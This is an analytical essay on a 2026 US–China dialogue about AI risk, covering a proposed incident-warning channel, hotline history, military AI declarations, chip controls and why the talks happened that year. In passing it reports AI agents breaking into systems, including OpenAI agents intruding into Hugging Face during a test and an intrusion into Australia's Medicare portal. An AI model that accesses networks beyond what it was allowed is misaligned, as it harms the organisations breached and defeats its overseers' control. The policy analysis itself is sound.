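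Xi and Trump endorsed the channel in Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts together, and they are nearly identical except in the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, published a day later, still used "AI". The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American version and "in" November in both the Chinese version and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

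It is not clear whether that exchange took place. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue takes the stage") that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. It said that officials were preparing the exchange through the trade-talks channel and had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. Xi and Trump talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that conversation doesn't seem to have been the planned exchange. Five days later, a caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The caption accompanied an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"). If officials did meet on the 27th, it is not known who attended. Bessent and He led in September and would be the natural choice.

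### What the channel can do so far

Chinese officials deliberately left the hard questions for November. People close to the negotiations said that time had been very short in September, according to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). The article comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, so its list of open questions is probably close to Beijing's own.

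It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then set rules on which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. It argues that without reports, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risk is changing. This is a good reason for a channel that carries reports of small incidents as well as emergencies.

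Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that the presidents were to work out the details on 19 November. Neither the accounts of their meeting nor Bessent's interview the next day included any details.

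| Question | What the governments have settled | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Either side can warn the other of a serious AI incident | Whether a government that suspects an attack can use it to ask questions |
| Definition of an incident | None published | Stolen models, intrusions by agents, market crashes, loss of control |
| Speed and content | None published | A deadline and a minimum set of facts |
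| Who answers | None published | Finance officials, a cyber agency or the armed forces |
| A warning that never comes | None published | Whether silence has consequences |

It matters who answers, because different incidents call for different officials. If trading software went out of control and knocked ten per cent off share prices in Hong Kong and New York, Bessent and He would be the right people to talk. If an American AI agent were reading files in a Chinese power company's network, the officials who needed to talk would be in security agencies that don't attend trade consultations.

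A government also can't pass on what it doesn't know. Australia did not learn of the June intrusion into its Medicare portal until September. If the portal had been Chinese, a channel between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning that summer unless OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told the American government. For the channel to work, each government would have to require its own companies to report such incidents within hours or days.

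China's record with hotlines is another reason for doubt. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a line to the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a favour that it withdraws when it objects to the other side's conduct, but a channel for accidents is useful only if it works during a dispute.

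On 2 and 3 November, defence officials from both countries met in Washington for the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication, a sign that attitudes may be changing. They discussed ways to exchange information quickly, and the Pentagon promised further talks. The published account does not mention AI, although the two militaries would have to take any misunderstanding to this group.

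### Restraint that would cost something

Talking is cheap for both governments, so their conduct on limits tells more. They have had several chances to accept one.

In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a declaration calling for human responsibility over AI weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. Neither China nor the United States signed. The United States had supported the blueprint from the previous summit, in Seoul, while China had supported only the vaguer text from the first summit.

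Signing the declaration would have revealed little because it was not binding. A refusal is more informative, although a state may refuse only because it dislikes the forum or one of the paragraphs. Even so, two states that claimed a special responsibility for AI would ordinarily want to sign a mild statement about using it responsibly, or would explain what was wrong with it.

Both governments had another chance in late 2025, when the General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command. It urged nuclear-armed states to affirm publicly that their command systems would stay under human control. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States voted against it and China did not support it. Both governments could fairly say that the resolution covered more of their command systems than the Lima statement did.

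The evidence of Beijing's position on slowing the development of frontier models is second-hand. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, says China has rejected a slowdown, and Trump says China, too, favors leaving the technology alone. Xi's published remarks don't reject a slowdown. According to Daily Sabah, he asked last summer for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", all of which a country could have without slowing development.

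Beijing has a practical reason to avoid a freeze. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States and 10 per cent to China, according to Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026). If both countries halved what they built from now on, the United States would give up far more capacity but keep its lead of about seven to one. If they agreed on the same ceiling, China could catch up. Each government would therefore call a different kind of slowdown fair, and the argument from responsibility doesn't determine which is right.

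China's rules for its own developers should be the best test, because Beijing can change them on its own. Its main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion. Companies that break the rules can lose the right to operate. In some respects, these obligations are heavier than anything American companies face. But much of what officials check is whether the model gives politically forbidden answers.

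The 2023 rules also leave out systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model that is very good at breaking into networks and tests it by running thousands of copies inside the company. The laboratory would have no obligations under the rules until it launched a service. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. The type of accident that the incident channel is for can therefore happen entirely before the 2023 rules apply.

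In September 2025 Chinese standards officials published a second version of their AI safety framework, which discusses the loss of human control but is guidance, not law. MacCarthy expects Beijing to go on to require that the most capable Chinese models stay closed. That would be a bigger sacrifice, because Chinese companies win users abroad with free models. It would be better evidence of a sense of duty than another UN initiative, though a wish for political control could also explain it.

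Abiri argues that, since the two sides have agreed to discuss risks, they should next use their talks to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would shift the talks from emergencies to domestic rules, which neither government has shown much wish to discuss with the other.

The United States seems no more restrained than China. In September, during the visit that produced the channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His government has also asked the G20 group of large economies, whose summit it hosts in Miami in December, not to govern AI.

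### Does Washington accept the framing?

Bessent came close to accepting the claim on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said that as the technology advances, both sides would need to show how "two nations can reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

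Bessent's prepared text has "two nations". Sputnik's English report paraphrased him as saying "two major countries", and its Chinese edition put the equivalent, 两个大国, in quotation marks as if he had said it. These Russian reports wrongly make it seem that he took up Beijing's phrase.

The idea is nonetheless similar, since he argued that a leading position brings responsibilities, as Xi had done on the White House lawn. He also applied it to both countries, rather than treating leadership as belonging to the United States alone. In the same speech he said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries, and that their interests would not always coincide.

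Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He met Xi that afternoon and afterwards called minimal safeguards a positive thing.

The treasury secretary's moderate position and the president's refusal to be bound are more compatible than they appear. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had written in September that the United States was committed to dialogue on superintelligence, but that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington accepts talks between the two leading powers but rejects rules that other countries would help to write.

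Chinese officials answer the charge that the bilateral talks amount to a G2 by saying that the talks lead towards the United Nations. Washington has accepted the talks but rejected the UN part of the argument, which leaves Beijing in an odd position. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to build international frameworks. On this point he is closer than Trump to Xi's stated position, but he isn't part of the dialogue.

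Some American politicians want more restraint than either president has offered. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Her argument is based on what the technology might do, so it would hold even if China had no AI industry.

### Time and chips

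American sceptics think that China talks about responsibility because talking commits it to little and, being behind, it gains from anything that slows the United States. They argue that long negotiations give Chinese laboratories time to catch up, and that each summit makes Washington a little more reluctant to announce new chip controls that might spoil it. David Sacks's objection about verification strengthens their case, because a dishonest government can safely break a promise that nobody can check.

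The suspicion is reasonable, since Chinese officials regularly put safety and chip controls in the same speech. The American side also has a weak point that Beijing could exploit. Bessent, who runs the AI talks, had spoken of differences over chip restrictions between the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules, though he played down those differences after Shenzhen. If he wants the dialogue to succeed, he has a motive to argue for looser rules.

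So far the talks have produced little. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi received Trump anyway. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. Trump had opened H200 sales in December 2025, months before the governments agreed to talk about AI risk. If Beijing had mainly wanted American chips, it would be strange for Chinese companies to order so few of the available ones, though Chinese officials may still want the better chips that Washington withholds.

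The charge that China is using the talks to buy time is also weak, since the United States has not agreed to slow anything down. It would be stronger if the talks turned to mutual limits. For a warning channel, the sceptics' case rests on the risk that Americans will relax because the channel exists, and Bessent's speeches don't suggest that he has.

The Chinese reply is that the United States is the irresponsible party, because it uses safety as an excuse to hold others back. According to Hoje Macau, Xi also objected in his July speech in Shanghai to "placing the security of one country above that of the others". Cui Yige's experts made this complaint about Anthropic, and Chinese officials could make it about distillation charges generally. On this view, an accusation of theft that comes with a request for sanctions is a way to hurt a commercial rival.

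The computing figures are the strongest support for this reply. If the worst danger is loss of control of the largest systems, most of the new computing capacity that could produce it is in the United States, and export controls do not limit it. The controls may even encourage American companies to move faster to use their lead. The reply is weaker on misuse by criminals, because that risk depends on how many organisations can train a dangerous model. Beijing would also object to the controls whether or not it cared about safety, so we can infer little about its motives from the objection.

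Bessent gave his own version of the charge on 20 November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If that is his view, he has good reason to use the dialogue to ask Beijing what safeguards those models have. Neither government has said whether he did.

### Why the talks happened in 2026

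The responsibility argument can't explain the timing by itself, because it had been available for nearly two years without leading to a meeting.

Fear of AI was one thing that changed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the two presidents agreed on a dialogue in May. Bessent said then that the aim was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which fits a scare about a model that finds software flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by September the American side was proposing alerts for AI incidents. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, drew the connection directly and thought a hotline could help in cases like the OpenAI break-ins.

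Fear does not explain everything. A frightened government would probably also act at home, but Trump kept refusing guardrails. The July incident can't have caused the agreement to talk, because it happened two months later.

Trade bargaining explains the timing of the steps on AI. Each took place at a meeting about something else, usually tariffs, and trade officials ran the preparations. The year-long suspensions agreed in Busan were due to run out on 10 November 2026, so both sides had to meet that autumn anyway. The summits also produced a "Board of Trade" to choose 30 billion dollars' worth of goods in each direction for tariff cuts. A dialogue on AI is easier to concede than a tariff cut and gives both governments a good result to announce.

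The Chinese Commerce Ministry counts eight rounds of trade consultations between the two governments by late September, and their first AI dialogue came only with the eighth. If trade officials had only wanted another item to bargain over, they could have added AI a year earlier. So bargaining explains the venue and the officials' rank better than it explains why they chose to discuss AI.

Kyle Chan of Brookings also suggests that Trump, though he wants to win the race, feels free to discuss it with his rival because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Bessent said much the same in May. This implies that American interest could fade if Chinese models caught up. A warning channel would matter most then, because Chinese agents would be causing more of the incidents.

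Most likely, Mythos and the agent break-ins made Washington want a warning line, and the trade talks became the venue because cabinet-level officials were already meeting there. Beijing needed less persuading, since Fu Ying and Zhao Hai were asking for cooperation before anyone had heard of Mythos, and a dialogue between equals suited Xi for reasons of status as well as safety. The responsibility argument probably had most of its effect in Beijing, where it let Xi accept an American proposal as something China had wanted all along.
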